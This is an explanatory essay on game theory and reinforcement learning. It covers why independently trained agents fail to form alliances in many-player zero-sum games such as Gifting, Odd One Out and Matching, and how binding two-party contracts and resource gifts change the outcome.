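# Why independent learning agents fail to form alliances in economic competition, and how peer-to-peer contracts enable them

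## What are alliances, independent learners and social dilemmas?

An alliance is a group of players, at least two and fewer than all, who act for their joint gain against the rest. Small firms ally against a market leader, and parties ally in a parliament. An alliance can benefit its members even when the total prize is fixed, because two players who stop competing with each other can take more from a third. Alliances are hard to start because whoever helps first has to trust the partner to help back, and the partner often does better by taking the help and returning none.

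*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) named this difficulty the alliance dilemma and studied it in artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Agents that trained separately did not learn to ally unless they could sign two-party contracts. The paper draws mostly on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each player's outcome depends on what the others do, and a little on machine learning.

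### Two players, and then a third

In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, illustrates this with a penalty kick. The kicker shoots left, right or down the middle, and the goalkeeper picks at the same moment. With Forgó's invented numbers, a kicker who always shoots to the same side scores only 5 goals in 10 once the keeper notices, and a keeper who always stays in the middle concedes at most 8. Each can guarantee a better result by randomising. A kicker who shoots to each side about 42% of the time and down the middle about 17% scores on roughly 72% of kicks, whatever the keeper does, and a keeper who moves with the same frequencies concedes no more than that.

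John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap closes in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options. This is the minimax theorem. Let A be the table of payoffs to the first player, and let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players choose their options. Then

$$\max_x \min_y \, x^{\top} A y \;=\; \min_y \max_x \, x^{\top} A y \;=\; V$$

The highest payoff the first player can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which the second player can limit the first. This payoff, V, is the value of the game. A player can use a minimax strategy without knowing anything about the opponent. The two players also have nothing to negotiate over, because any deal that gave one of them more than the guaranteed payoff would give the other less, and the other would refuse it.

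The same reasoning covers constant-sum games, in which the payoffs always add up to the same total, though not necessarily zero. *Towards Principled Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Symmetric Games* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that such a game becomes zero-sum if we subtract a constant from everyone's payoffs, which doesn't change anyone's incentives.

With a third player, two players can both gain by helping each other at the third's expense. Suppose three bakeries, A, B and C, share a town of 90 customers. A and B can each help the other, say by recommending its bread. The helper loses 10 customers and its partner gains 25. Of those 25, 15 come from C, which carries on as before.

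| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither helps | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Only A helps | 20 | 55 | 15 |
| Only B helps | 55 | 20 | 15 |
| Both help | 45 | 45 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 90, so every outcome is Pareto efficient for the three bakeries together, meaning that no change can make one better off without making another worse off. But moving from the first row to the last benefits A and B, who gain 15 customers each, while C, the outsider, loses 30. According to Colman in *Multi-person cooperative games*, the German sociologist Georg Simmel was apparently the first to see that a majority can outvote an individual in a group of three but not in a pair.

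### Equilibrium

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built their theory of many-player games on coalitions. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, instead assumed that each player acts alone, without collaborating or communicating. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may randomise.

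The game between A and B has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which neither helps. If B refuses, A gets 30 by refusing and 20 by helping. If B helps, A gets 55 by refusing and 45 by helping. A gets more by refusing in both cases, and B faces the same payoffs. The definition does not require an equilibrium to be good for the players in it, or for any pair of them. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, which Nash shared, Mäler gave the example of trade wars, in which each party acts rationally but the result is collectively irrational.

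With three or more players an equilibrium strategy also stops being safe. Ge and colleagues show this with a three-way vote in which the minority loses: "everyone votes 0" and "everyone votes 1" are both equilibria, and a player who sticks to the first loses every round to two opponents who stick to the second. (Programs have nonetheless reached or passed human level at six-player poker and four-player mahjong, so a third player hardly makes such games hopeless. But poker is a forgiving case. Nash thought it the most obvious target for a theory without coalitions, because its ethics of fair play already require everyone to play alone.)

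When players move in turn, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would not carry out. Suppose a chain store threatens a ruinous price war against anyone who opens a shop next door, and a rival believes the threat and stays away. Neither gains by changing course alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the rival did open, the store would lose less by sharing the market than by fighting, so it would not fight. The economist Reinhard Selten excluded such cases with subgame perfection, which Econlib, an online economics library, dates to 1965. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player gains by deviating alone at any point of the game, including points that play never reaches. Mäler described the effect as the exclusion of empty threats and promises.

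Promises matter more for alliances. If A decides first and B second, B can promise to return any help. But once A has helped, B gets 45 by keeping the promise and 55 by breaking it. A foresees this and refuses to help, and then B has no reason to help either. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both get 30, just as when they chose at the same time.

### Social dilemmas

Game theorists have a standard way to describe the trouble between A and B. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, which gives four payoffs:

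- R, the reward when both cooperate;
- P, the punishment when both defect;
- T, the temptation, which goes to a player who defects on a cooperator;
- S, the sucker's payoff, which goes to that cooperator.

Hughes and colleagues call the game a social dilemma if R > P, R > S, and at least one of T > R and P > S holds. They call T > R greed, meaning that a player gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates, and P > S fear, meaning that a player facing a defector does better to defect as well. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S. The table applies these measures to the two bakeries and to three classic games, whose payoffs come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017).

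| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two bakeries | 45 | 20 | 55 | 30 | 10 | 10 |

In Chicken, a player has reason to defect only if the other cooperates. In Stag Hunt, no payoff is higher than that of joint cooperation, so the only reason to defect is doubt that the partner will cooperate. Both reasons apply in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the bakeries' game.

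A dilemma is strict if 2R > T + S also holds. When this fails, two players can beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. With R = 3, T = 7 and S = 0, taking turns earns each of them an average of 3.5 a round. Leibo and colleagues require every social dilemma to satisfy this inequality. Hughes and colleagues make it optional, so more games count as dilemmas under their definition, and they note that several experimental papers on cooperation use games that violate it. The definitions also assume that both players face the same four payoffs, which real firms seldom do. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) handles unequal players by applying the conditions to each player's own payoffs.

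With C's behaviour held fixed, A and B face a social dilemma inside a larger constant-sum game, which is roughly the definition of an alliance dilemma.

### Agents that learn alone

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, acts and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in the long run. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions. Later rewards are usually discounted. Hughes and colleagues multiply rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

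A policy gradient is one way to do the adjusting. The learning rule works out in which direction a small change of the policy would raise the agent's own expected reward, takes a small step that way and repeats. If bakery A helps with probability p and B with probability q, A can expect

$$30 - 10p + 25q$$

customers. The slope with respect to p is −10 whatever B does, so each step makes A less likely to help. The term 25q is worth more to A than its own help costs, but it depends on B's policy, and A's update has no handle on it. (A real agent does not know this formula. It estimates the slope from experience, by making actions more likely when they turn out better than expected and less likely when they turn out worse. Hughes and colleagues use a version called advantage actor-critic, in which part of the agent's neural network learns to predict the reward, so that there is an expectation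 to compare with.)

An independent learner learns from its own rewards alone and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues explain that when one agent learns, the other experiences only a slowly changing environment, and neither reasons about how the other is learning. They call this a kind of bounded rationality and adopt it to keep the learning problem tractable. It is a strong assumption about agents that are supposed to find allies, since an alliance consists largely of each side changing what the other does.

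In the Gathering game, two independent learners move around a small grid and collect apples, which are worth a reward of 1 each and grow back after a while. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for some time. Hitting earns no reward in itself, but it leaves more apples for the agent that fired. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or removals lasted longer.

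The game also shows how to find a social dilemma when no single action counts as cooperation. Leibo and colleagues took peaceful and aggressive policies from the different training conditions, played them against each other, and took R, S, T and P from the total rewards. These payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma. They call a game with this property a sequential social dilemma, a definition that *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) also adopts. Instead of using the policy gradient, their agents estimated the value of each action and mostly picked the highest, so independent learners can use different learning rules.

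### Talk and commitment

Letting bakeries A and B talk, an obvious remedy, would tell A little about whether B will return its help. B wants the help whether or not it means to return it, so it has reason to promise either way. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it doesn't itself affect the sender's payoff, it binds nobody, and an outsider such as a court cannot check it. Cheap talk can be enough when interests align. For example, two friends who want to meet need only name a café, since neither gains by sending the other to the wrong one.

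A commitment changes what the speaker can do later, or the payoff from doing it. Suppose B gives a notary a deposit worth 15 customers, which B forfeits if it takes A's help and gives none in return. B then gets 55 − 15 = 40 by breaking the promise and 45 by keeping it, so A can safely go first. Any deposit above 10, the size of the greed in this game, would be enough. More drastically, an outside authority could carry out the promised action itself, leaving B no choice.

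Forgó divides game theory into cooperative games, whose rules allow binding agreements, and non-cooperative games, whose rules do not. Two parties in a parliament make such an agreement when they sign a pact on how to vote. Nash imagined an umpire who enforces the coalitions. For software agents, the program that runs the game can be the umpire.

### The 2020 paper

Hughes and five colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, aimed to define the problem of forming alliances mathematically, show that reinforcement learning methods that had done very well in two-player zero-sum games fail at it, and offer contracts as a simple mechanism that lets learning agents succeed. They chose many-player zero-sum games because these force agents to adapt to one another while keeping a clear measure of who is playing well, which researchers lose when payoffs have no fixed sum. To their knowledge, nobody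 had yet studied how learning agents with a channel for contracts form alliances in such games. This claim is fairly narrow, since an earlier algorithm, Coco-Q, had already given pairs of learning agents binding contracts and side payments, and while the paper was in review another group published a method for negotiating contracts by search instead of reinforcement learning.

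## When is forming an alliance a social dilemma?

To define an alliance dilemma, Hughes and colleagues take a constant-sum game with many players, fix the behaviour of all but two of them, and ask whether those two face a social dilemma. Suppose every player chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. Let $U_i$ be player i's payoff, and let every player k other than i and j follow a fixed policy $\pi_k$. That leaves i and j with a two-player game, in which i's payoff is an average over what the others do:

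$$\bar U_i(a_i, a_j) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{a_k \sim \pi_k}\big[\,U_i(a_i, a_j, a_{\text{others}})\,\big]$$

If these payoffs meet the conditions for a social dilemma (R > P, R > S, and greed or fear), i and j face an alliance dilemma.

So whether there is a dilemma depends on both the outsiders' behavior and the rules of the game. If bakery C had responded to A and B, their payoffs would have been different. Hughes and colleagues call a player with a fixed policy "stubborn", and they count a game as an alliance dilemma if at least one stubborn policy creates a dilemma for the other players.

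### Three players with two actions each

The smallest games in which forming an alliance can be a social dilemma have three players, two actions and the same rules for everyone. Hughes and colleagues describe them with two numbers, p and q, each between 0 and 1. The prize is worth 1 in total.

| Choices | The player who is alone | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| All three match | – | 1/3 (all three players) |
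| One plays 1, two play 0 | p | (1 − p)/2 |
| One plays 0, two play 1 | q | (1 − q)/2 |

Symmetry and the fixed total allow few games outside this family. If all three players do the same thing, each must get a third of the total, and if only two do, they must split equally what the third player doesn't get. Only the limits on p and q are a real restriction.

Now let the third player be stubborn and always play 0. The other two face this game, with the row player's payoff shown:

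| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Play 0 | 1/3 | (1 − p)/2 |
| Play 1 | p | (1 − q)/2 |

Either action might be the cooperative one, so we have to try both.

Suppose playing 0 is cooperation. Then R = 1/3, S = (1 − p)/2, T = p and P = (1 − q)/2. R > P holds when q is above 1/3, and R > S holds when p is above 1/3. The greed condition, T > R, also holds when p is above 1/3. The two players therefore face a dilemma whenever p and q are both above 1/3.

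Suppose instead that playing 1 is cooperation. Then R = (1 − q)/2, S = p, T = (1 − p)/2 and P = 1/3. The condition R > P requires q < 1/3. Fear requires p < 1/3, and greed requires p < q, which also puts p below 1/3 because q < 1/3. Whenever p and q are both below 1/3, R > 1/3 > S, so R > S also holds and the two players face a dilemma.

If p and q are on opposite sides of 1/3, there is no dilemma. Say p is above and q below. Then action 1 is the better choice whatever the other two do, and two players who both take it get at least a third each. (This also covers a stubborn player who randomises. A stubborn player who always plays 1 just swaps the roles of p and q, which leaves both regions where they were.)

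The share of games with a dilemma is therefore an area in the unit square:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 \;=\; \tfrac{4}{9} + \tfrac{1}{9} \;=\; \tfrac{5}{9} \;\approx\; 55.6\%$$

Hughes and colleagues estimated this share at 54% by simulation. They drew 1,000 games at random and tried 11 stubborn policies on each, with the probability of playing 0 rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A sample of that size typically misses the true share by one or two percentage points, so the estimate is consistent with the algebraic result.

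The algebra also gives the share of strict dilemmas, which must meet the extra condition 2R > T + S. This condition always holds when p and q are both below 1/3 and never holds when both are above it. Strict dilemmas therefore make up 1/9 of all games (11.1%), or a fifth of the games with a dilemma. Hughes and colleagues write that 54% of games contain a dilemma, "with 12% of these being strict", but the 12% fits a share of all 1,000 games and is much too low for a share of the dilemmas.

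Cooperation means different things in the two regions. When p and q are high, being alone is an advantage. If both players defect, they leave the stubborn player alone, and that player gets q, which is more than a third. If both cooperate, all three match and each gets a third, so cooperation only keeps the stubborn player from profiting. These dilemmas aren't strict, because the pair would do better if exactly one of them broke away each time, collecting (1 + p)/2 between them instead of 2/3. When p and q are low, being alone is a disadvantage, and the two players cooperate by jointly leaving the stubborn player alone, which is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by an alliance.

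Greed is always present in the high region and fear in the low region, but games in either region often have both. With p = 0 and q = 0.2, for example, the payoffs against a player who always plays 0 are R = 0.4, T = 0.5, S = 0 and P = 0.33, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whenever p and q differ in either region, a stubborn player who always plays a particular one of the two actions leaves the others in a game with both greed and fear.

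### Odd One Out and Matching

Hughes and colleagues single out two simple three-player games. In Odd One Out, a player who chooses differently from the other two wins the whole prize. In Matching, that player gets nothing and the other two share the prize. In both games, each player gets a third if all three make the same choice.

| Game against a player who always plays 0 | Cooperating means | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
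|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd One Out (p = q = 1) | playing 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Matching (p = q = 0) | playing 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

(The main text of the paper misprints these parameters as p = 1, q = 0 for Odd One Out and p = 0, q = 1 for Matching. The paper's own payoff table and the rules of the games require the values given here, and its appendix has p = q = 1 for Odd One Out. The misprinted values would describe games with no dilemma at all.)

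In Odd One Out, the dilemma comes entirely from greed. When the stubborn player and one partner both play 0, the other partner can take everything by playing 1. If both partners play 1, the stubborn player is the odd one out and takes everything. Partners who took strict turns at playing 1 would average 1/2 each. If they have to randomise separately, Hughes and colleagues calculate that their best shared policy is to match the stubborn player three quarters of the time, which averages 3/8 each.

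Matching has no greed in it. Two players who both play 1 get half the prize each, and neither could do better by switching. But a player who moves to 1 while the partner stays at 0 gets nothing, where staying put would have brought a third. So each has to be confident that the other will move. (Learning from one's own rewards alone tends to end in mutual defection in both games, for reasons that belong with the learning dynamics.)

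Whether forming an alliance is a dilemma also depends on how predictable the stubborn player is. Suppose this third player flips a fair coin in Odd One Out. The other two can then play opposite actions, one always 0 and one always 1, and each wins half the time. Switching would lower either player's chance of winning to 1/6, so neither has a reason to switch. A dilemma appears only when the stubborn player chooses the same action more than three quarters of the time. In Matching, any bias towards one action is enough. This is consistent with Hughes and colleagues' sample, where dilemmas became more common as the stubborn policy became more deterministic.

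### How far the count reaches

The 54% covers only one family of tiny games in which all players are interchangeable. The calculation gives equal weight to every value of p and q between 0 and 1, though nobody has reason to believe these values are equally likely in markets or parliaments. It also includes a game if any of the 11 stubborn policies creates a dilemma, whether or not a sensible player would adopt that policy. The figure is therefore too limited to show that about half of competitive situations contain an alliance dilemma, or to support Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that alliance dilemmas are ubiquitous.

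Within the family, though, the finding that at least half of games are dilemmas doesn't depend on drawing p and q uniformly. Suppose both are drawn independently from the same distribution, with probability f of falling above 1/3 and 1 − f of falling below. The share of games with a dilemma is then f² + (1 − f)², which is always at least one half. The share of strict dilemmas is (1 − f)², which can be anything from none to all, so the split between greed and fear does depend on the distribution.

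*Fairness over Equality* requires greed to hold for both players or fear to hold for both. An unequal pair, in which one firm is only greedy and the other only fearful, would not count as a social dilemma, although the two firms might find it just as hard to ally.

### When the outsider responds

The definition's most questionable assumption is that the outsider does not respond to the alliance. Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*. They work out how far two players can reduce the payoff of a third who responds as well as possible, and they solve the problem for all symmetric zero-sum games with three players and two actions.

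In terms of p and q, their result is that the pair can hold the outsider below an equal share exactly when both numbers are on the same side of 1/3. This is the same 5/9 of the square where a stubborn player can create a dilemma, so an alliance there also has value against a player who isn't stubborn.

The pair needs different things to collect the prize in the two regions. In Odd One Out, which Buck and colleagues call "odd man in", the partners only need to settle on opposite actions. The outsider must match one of them and so gets nothing, even if it knows the plan. But the outsider decides which partner wins. If A always plays 0 and B always plays 1, an outsider who always plays 0 gives every prize to B, so A has good reason to insist on swapping roles.

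In Matching ("odd man out"), the partners have to match each other without letting the outsider predict their move. With a shared coin that the outsider can't see, they leave it with an average of 1/6 and take 5/12 each. Buck and colleagues show that if the partners can only agree on probabilities in advance and must then choose independently, an outsider who knows those probabilities can always get back to 1/3, so the partners gain nothing from the alliance unless they can coordinate each move. With three actions, there are intermediate cases. In one version of three-player rock-paper-scissors, partners who choose independently capture some, but not all, of the gain from a full alliance.

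*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks at the same problem from the outsider's side, asking when a player can count on an equal share of a symmetric game. Its main example is Matching, with the payoffs shifted and rescaled. The paper proves that in some games no strategy secures an equal share against opponents whose strategies are fixed but different from each other, even if the opponents don't coordinate their random choices. In Odd One Out, for example, if one opponent always plays 0 and the other always plays 1, the third player gets nothing whatever it does, even if the opponents never formed an alliance.

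### When a gift pays for itself

An outsider's response can also remove the dilemma. In some contests, unlike in the bakeries' game, a player can gain by giving resources to an ally and getting nothing back, because the gift changes what their common opponent does.

The theory comes from a family of models known as Colonel Blotto games, which Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, survey. Two sides divide limited budgets among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins its value. In the variant called the General Lotto game, each side has to respect its budget only on average, which makes the mathematics tractable. If the contests are worth φ in total, a player with budget X who meets an opponent with budget Y can expect

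$$\varphi\,\frac{X}{2Y} \;\text{ if } X \le Y, \qquad \varphi\left(1 - \frac{Y}{2X}\right) \;\text{ if } X > Y$$

Adding a third player makes an alliance possible. Players 1 and 2 fight the same adversary over separate sets of contests, and each cares only about its own set. The total value is fixed, so this is a constant-sum game among the three. Before the adversary decides how to divide its budget between the two sets, one of the other players may publicly give part of its own budget to the other.

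*Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games* (Shah and Marden, 2026) gives an example in which Player 1 has a budget of 0.4 for contests worth 12, Player 2 has 1.6 for contests worth 10, and the adversary has 1. The paper's formulas give the following payoffs for gifts of different sizes from Player 2 to Player 1.

| Gift | Player 1 | Player 2 | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 9.61 | 9.65 |
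| 0.20 | 3.60 | 10.00 | 8.40 |
| 0.68 | 6.44 | 10.00 | 5.56 |
| 0.70 | 11.50 | 4.95 | 5.55 |

Without a gift, the adversary spends about 88% of its budget against Player 1, who is the easier target, and the rest against Player 2. After Player 2 makes a gift of 0.20, Player 1 is strong enough to require the adversary's whole budget but is still the easier target, so the adversary stops competing against Player 2 and both allies gain. If the adversary had kept its original split, the gift would have lowered Player 2's payoff from 9.61 to 9.56, and Player 2 would have had reason not to make it.

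In the last row, a gift of 0.70 makes Player 2 the easier target, so the adversary attacks it instead and Player 2 loses half of what it had. Player 1 would much prefer that outcome. The allies agree that there should be a gift but disagree sharply about its size.

Exactly when does a gift help both? Hakobyan, Shah and Marden (2026), in *Forming Alliances in the Fog of War*, restate conditions that the economists Dan Kovenock and Brian Roberson found in 2012. Let Player 2 be the one with more budget per unit of contest value, and let Y be the adversary's whole budget. A weak adversary already leaves Player 2 alone, so Player 2 has nothing to gain from giving. Against an adversary of middling strength, a gift from Player 2 can benefit both players if

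$$\frac{X_1 + X_2}{Y} \;>\; 2\sqrt{\frac{\varphi_2 X_1}{\varphi_1 X_2}}$$

Against a strong opponent, the left-hand side becomes 1 − X₁/X₂, and the condition is harder to meet. If the two sets of contests are worth the same, the giver needs nearly six times the receiver's budget. So gifts of this kind go from rich allies to poor ones, and allies of similar strength can't rely on them when their common opponent is strong.

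Weakening oneself is not enough. Paarporn and Marden report that a player who publicly throws away part of its budget never gains by it. The resources have to reach the ally, where they draw the adversary's attention. (Conceding some of one's contests to the adversary can pay, because it makes the rest of that front less attractive.)

A gift can benefit both allies even when they don't know every player's exact budget. Hakobyan and colleagues consider allies who know the adversary's budget only to within some percentage, and they count a gift as safe if it benefits both allies at every budget in that range. For any margin below 100%, they find a region of games in which a safe gift exists. The same is true when the allies are unsure of each other's budgets. A given pair, however, may be able to tolerate much less uncertainty. If Player 2's budget in their running example is 1.2 instead of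 1.6, a safe gift exists only if the allies know the adversary's budget to within about 24%. With a wider margin, the adversary might be so weak that it is already ignoring Player 2. The pair can tolerate more uncertainty about each other's budgets, and a safe gift still exists at a margin of 60%.

Shah and Marden distinguish transfers that benefit both allies from transfers that raise only their combined payoff. In almost every game, one ally can raise the combined payoff by giving the other part of its budget. But transferring only budget, or only contests, benefits both allies in just a limited set of games. In the remaining games, the allies could raise their combined payoff, but one of them would have to accept a loss. If they can exchange budget for contests, both can gain in almost every game. The model assumes that allies carry out the transfers they agree on.

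## Why do independent learners miss alliances that would pay?

Independent learners miss alliances because each one changes its policy in the direction that increases its own expected reward, and in most alliance dilemmas that direction leads away from cooperation. We can show this in the smallest games with a few lines of algebra.

### Following the slope

Suppose two learners face a stubborn third player. Let u be the first learner's chance of cooperating and v the second's. The first learner can expect

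$$J_1 = uv\,R + u(1-v)\,S + (1-u)v\,T + (1-u)(1-v)\,P$$

and the slope with respect to its own policy is

$$\frac{\partial J_1}{\partial u} = -\big[\,v\,(T-R) + (1-v)\,(P-S)\,\big]$$

So the slope is the negative of a weighted average of greed and fear, with greed weighted by the partner's chance of cooperating and fear by the partner's chance of defecting. For the two bakeries, greed and fear are both 10, which makes the slope a constant −10.

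In Matching, cooperating means playing the opposite of the stubborn player. Greed is 0 and fear is 1/3, so the slope is −(1 − v)/3, which is negative unless the partner is certain to cooperate. Both learners therefore drift towards copying the stubborn player and end up with 1/3 each instead of 1/2, even though the complete alliance is a Nash equilibrium.

In Odd One Out, cooperating means matching the stubborn player. Greed is 2/3 and fear is 0, so the slope is −2v/3, and a learner gains more by breaking away the more often its partner matches. Both learners drift towards never matching, where the stubborn player wins the whole prize every time. Matching three quarters of the time would have earned each learner 3/8.

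A learner's update leaves out how much its cooperation benefits its partner. In Odd One Out, when both learners match less than three quarters of the time, a small increase in one learner's matching raises its partner's payoff by more than it lowers the learner's own, but only the learner's loss enters the update. At three quarters the gain and the loss are equal, which is why that is their best shared policy.

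Even learners that counted their partner's gain could fail to form an alliance in Matching. If both cooperate with the same probability x, each has an expected payoff of x/2 + (1 − x)²/3. This falls from 1/3 as x rises from 0 to 1/4 and returns to 1/3 only at x = 1/2, so a little cooperation is worse for both learners than none. Two learners that started below 1/4 and followed the slope of their average payoff would end up copying the stubborn player.

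Hughes and colleagues conclude from these two games that gradient-based learning fails to resolve alliance dilemmas, but the formula allows exceptions. One is the three-player game with p = 0.2 and q = 0, which is close to Matching, when the stubborn player always plays 0. Greed is −0.1 and fear is 0.13, as in a Stag Hunt, and the slope is positive once the partner cooperates more than about 57% of the time. Learners who both start above that level will form the alliance. If the stubborn player always plays 1 instead, greed and fear are both positive and the learners fail from any starting point. Matching has zero greed, exactly on the border between these two cases, so it is a less typical example than it may seem.

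### Small differences at the start

The learners in these calculations use a softmax policy, which turns a score for each action into a probability. With this policy, learning slows sharply as a probability approaches 0 or 1. In Matching, two learners who cooperate 99% of the time drift away from the alliance about 30,000 times more slowly than two who cooperate half the time. A pair that starts close to an alliance could therefore look stable throughout a short experiment.

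Hughes and colleagues found that small differences in the learners' starting points or learning rates led to very different paths in Odd One Out. This happens because each learner's matching falls at a rate that depends on how often the other matches, so the learner that gives up first removes the other's reason to follow. The table shows the results of the learning equations when the second learner, which starts at 0.5, matches only 1% of the time.

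| First learner's starting chance of matching | Its chance at that moment | Second learner's share of the prize | Stubborn player's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 33% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 80% | 19% |

The first learner gets 1% or less in every row. The more willing it was to match at the start, the more its partner takes from it and the longer it keeps matching. In theory its matching also eventually falls to zero, but by then its slope is so shallow that this takes a very long time.

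The failure also occurs without a stubborn player, as Hughes and colleagues show in an appendix where all three players learn. If two players in Odd One Out play 0 with probabilities x and y, the third player's expected payoff rises with its own probability of playing 0 at a rate of 2(1 − x − y)/3, so it moves towards whichever action the others play less. All three playing 0 half the time is an unstable resting point, because any difference between the players grows. Eventually one player always plays 0, another always plays 1, and the third joins one of them. The player left alone wins everything, and Hughes and colleagues describe the other two as having failed to resolve their alliance dilemma.

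In Matching, the same calculation gives a slope of (x + y − 1)/3, so each player moves towards the action that the others play more, and all three end up playing the same action. Which action that is depends on chance. Ge and colleagues trained a player against copies of itself 100 times, using a learning rule called Hedge that shifts weight towards actions that would have done well. The player settled on always playing 0 in 52 runs and always playing 1 in the other 48. When training started from a policy that slightly favoured 1, it settled on 0 in 48 runs and on 1 in 52.

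The partners in Odd One Out would need memory to take strict turns at breaking away, and none of these policies has it. But learners with memory don't necessarily discover turn-taking. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repeatedly race for a single jar of honey. An agent that arrives alone gets the full prize, several that arrive together each get a small share, and if all the agents arrive together, none of them gets anything. With two agents, this is much like the choice the partners face in Odd One Out.

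The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and each learned from its own reward. They took turns less well than random agents. On one of six measures of turn-taking, learners without memory of earlier episodes scored 20% below chance in pairs and 92% below chance in groups of ten. Memory helped unevenly, with groups of five still scoring 76% below chance and groups of ten 10% below. A standard measure of fairness still often exceeded 0.9 because it compares only the agents' total rewards, regardless of the order in which they collected them.

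### The Gifting game

Hughes and colleagues then studied Gifting, a game in which players move one at a time, which makes it more natural to treat the others' policies as fixed at any given moment. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one chip of its own colour to another player or discard it. The game ends after 15 turns, when nobody has any chips of their own colour left. Whoever holds the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for the most share it equally.

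Players can't keep their own chips, so a player's final total consists entirely of chips received from others. Giving a chip away leaves the giver with as many chips as throwing it away, so a gift can hurt the giver only by raising a rival's total.

The dilemma is easiest to see with one chip each. Suppose A moves first, then B, then C, and C always discards.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B gives | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
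| Only A gives, to B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B gives, to A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B give to each other | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

So T = 1, R = 1/2, P = 1/3 and S = 0, and the game has both greed (1/2) and fear (1/3). It isn't a strict dilemma, because 2R equals T + S.

We can solve the game by starting from B's move. If A has given B a chip, B gets 1 by discarding its own chip and 1/2 by giving it to A. If A has discarded, B gets 1/3 by discarding and 0 by giving its chip to A. B discards in both cases. A can work this out in advance, so it expects 0 from giving and 1/3 from discarding, and it discards too.

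With any number of chips, everyone discarding every time is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the other two players always discard, a player cannot change its own total, and a gift can only raise a rival's. So no player can gain by deviating alone, whatever has happened earlier in the game.

But it isn't the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, because a player who can no longer win has no reason to prefer one move over another. Suppose again that each player starts with one chip and C can choose freely. If A gives its chip to B and B discards, C gets nothing whatever it does, so it loses nothing by giving its chip to A, which forces B to share the prize. If A and B both expect C to do this, B gains nothing by breaking a deal with A, and A does better by giving (1/2) than by discarding (1/3). An alliance can therefore form in equilibrium, with C enforcing it from outside. This is a weak guarantee,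 since C gains nothing by enforcing the deal. If C instead picks one of its three moves at random, B can expect 5/6 from breaking the deal and 1/2 from keeping it, while A can expect 1/6 from a deal that B breaks.

Five chips allow the partners to build trust one chip at a time, since A can stop giving as soon as B stops returning. But a lead of one chip wins the whole prize, so B could return four chips and discard the fifth. A would foresee this and withhold its own fifth chip. The fourth chip then becomes the last one worth cheating on, and the same reasoning rules out exchanging it or any chip before it. This argument assumes that C discards throughout. Real players often cooperate for a while in games with a known end, so the argument doesn't settle what learning agents will do.

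### Three learners, and a bot that copies

Hughes and colleagues trained three independent learners with advantage actor-critic. Each agent's neural network included a memory module, so its policy could depend on earlier moves in the game. The agents took random seats in each game, so they had to learn to play from every position. The researchers ran the training ten times, each time from a different random starting point.

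At first, the agents discarded different amounts, depending on how their networks happened to be initialized. Discarding then rose quickly, gifting fell to zero, and the games ended in three-way draws.

This result could have several explanations. The network might have been unable to represent a policy of trading, or the agents might not have made enough exchanges by chance to learn from them. They might also have failed to link a gift to the prize it helped to win, which arrives only at the end, up to 14 moves later. Hughes and colleagues tested for such problems by replacing the second player with a bot that always copied the first player's gifts and discards. The first player then learned to give its chips to the bot, and the two shared the prize.

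The same kind of agent can therefore learn to give gifts and connect them with a reward many moves later, provided that its partner reliably returns gifts. No agent in the original experiment had such a partner. Early in training, each agent's gifts depended little on what the others had given it, so discarding was the better response. Once all three had learned to discard, there were no gifts to return. Hughes and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can adapt to an institution that supports cooperation but cannot create reciprocity where none exists.

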